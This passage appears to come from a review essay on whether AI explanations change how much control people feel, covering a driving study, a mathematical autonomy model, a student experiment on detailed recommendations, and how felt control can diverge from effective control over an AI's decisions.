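The comparison theory predicts this. A passenger with no plan can adopt the AI's reason as their own, and the outcome will then match it, but a passenger who has just said they want to turn left can't easily do this when the car turns right. Explanations may therefore restore the feeling of control most in people who had no view of their own, who are also the people Kruglanski expects to seize on an answer.

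The preprint is about how much control people felt. It does not show that they were less likely to intervene when they felt more in control.

### Whether detailed reasons reduce autonomy

Other researchers claim that explanations instead reduce people's sense of control. Two 2026 papers from the University of Central Florida, with nearly the same title, describe this trade-off, but only one uses data from people.

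The theory comes from Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*. They treat autonomy, by which they mean felt control, as a quantity that drifts up or down while someone uses an AI. Reading an explanation makes people question their own judgment, which uses up working memory. If $I$ is the amount of information the AI gives, the rate of drift and the average level of autonomy after time $t$ are

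$$\mu(I) = \mu_0 - \beta I - \gamma I^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A_t] = A_0\,e^{\mu(I)\,t}.$$

Here $A_0$ is the starting level, $\mu_0$ is how fast autonomy recovers without explanations, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how fast information reduces it. If $\mu_0$ is 0.03 per minute, $\beta$ is 0.02 and $\gamma$ is 0.08, and $I$ runs from 0 to 1, autonomy stays level at $I = 0.5$. Over ten minutes, it rises by 22 per cent at $I = 0.25$ and falls by half at $I = 1$. In the full model, autonomy also fluctuates randomly, and people stop using the AI once their autonomy falls below a limit that depends on their working memory.

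Margondai and Mouloua conclude that an AI should explain itself while users feel in control and hold back once they are tired. They support this with computer simulations, but these use the model's own equations, so they show what follows from its assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true. In the model, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ must be positive, so information always lowers autonomy. Margondai and Mouloua also cite Buçinca and colleagues' forcing study as evidence that explanations help up to a point and then do harm, but that meal experiment varied when people saw an explanation, not how much of it they saw.

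The model makes predictions that researchers could test, for example by asking people every 30 seconds how much control they feel. It predicts that overloaded people will give up the AI's help, whereas the closure hypothesis predicts that satisfied people will accept that help too readily.

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 business students descriptions of workplace decisions, such as whom to hire, each with an AI's recommendation. Half the students saw a brief recommendation, and half saw the same recommendation with six to eight bullet points of reasons. After each description, students rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision" from 1 to 5.

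Students who saw the detailed reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, compared with 3.84 for those who saw the brief recommendation. The difference is small enough that a random student from the brief-recommendation group would report more autonomy than a random student from the other group about 55 per cent of the time. The paper gives results for six of the ten scenarios the students evaluated, and two of those six showed a significant difference. When the researchers asked about autonomy again at the end, the two groups gave almost identical answers (3.38 with detailed reasons and 3.37 without).

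Margondai and colleagues emphasise that the effect depended on personality. Among students who scored high on openness, those with detailed reasons felt slightly more autonomous than those without (3.95 against 3.89). Among the rest, those with detailed reasons felt less autonomous (3.64 against 3.80). The first difference is well within the margin of error. The researchers also compared students by four other personality traits, gender, age and experience with AI, so some differences would probably appear by chance.

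The students in this experiment imagined how they would feel and made no real decisions. A recommendation with eight reasons may have looked to them like a decision that someone else had already made.

If both this result and the driving result hold up, they may differ because people started with different amounts of control. The drivers had given up some control to the AI, and being given a reason restored some of their feeling of control. The students imagined decisions that were theirs to make, and a long list of reasons made those decisions feel less like their own. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, explanations and measures.

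### Felt control without effective control

An explanation could make people feel in control of a system they can't influence. Suppose the loan officer has to pass on the AI's refusals and can't change them or report errors. She wants to lend responsibly but hasn't formed a view of the next applicant. The AI refuses the applicant and explains that repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. She agrees with this rule and feels that she would have refused too. The outcome now matches her intention, so the refusal feels like her own decision, even though the AI would have refused the applicant whatever she thought.

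The reason makes her feel in control because people judge their control partly by whether the outcome fits their aims. To find out whether they have effective control, they would have to try to change the outcome, and someone who agrees with every decision never has cause to try. The feeling should break down the first time she wants to approve an applicant and finds that she can't, just as explanations had less effect on drivers when the AI had gone against their stated intention.

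The driving experiment comes closest to showing this. People who read explanations of why the car braked felt more in control, even though the explanations gave them no new way to control it. This suggests that felt control can rise while effective control stays the same. The experiment isn't evidence about people with no effective control, and it doesn't show that feeling more in control stopped anyone from correcting the AI.

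Smith-Renner and colleagues found something similar about feedback in their first experiment. They told participants that the model would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, but they never updated it during the study. People who could give feedback were still less frustrated than people who could not. However, the researchers did not measure how much control people felt they had, and explanations made frustration worse.

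Some designers regard such controls as useful. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that "illusory agency" may help in low-stakes settings, such as training, where a system can't act on everything users tell it. The article compares this to video games that let players feel they are shaping a fixed story. The same illusion would be harmful for someone who is supposed to catch an AI's errors, because they would wrongly believe that their reports were improving the system.

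It is also unclear how feeling in control affects whether people correct the system. They might see no need to change it, or they may take more care because they feel the decision is theirs. In Matschak and colleagues' study of price classification, people who held the AI more responsible for the outcome were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, which suggests that feeling responsible oneself may protect against errors.

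An experiment could test whether explanations create a false sense of control by giving every participant a button for reporting errors that works for only half of them. Within each half, some people would see explanations and some would not. After participants reported an error, the system would stop making it for those with a working button and keep making it for the others. If explanations do create a false sense of control, then among people whose button does nothing, those who see explanations should feel more in control, take longer to notice that the error persists, and stop reporting it sooner than those who don't.
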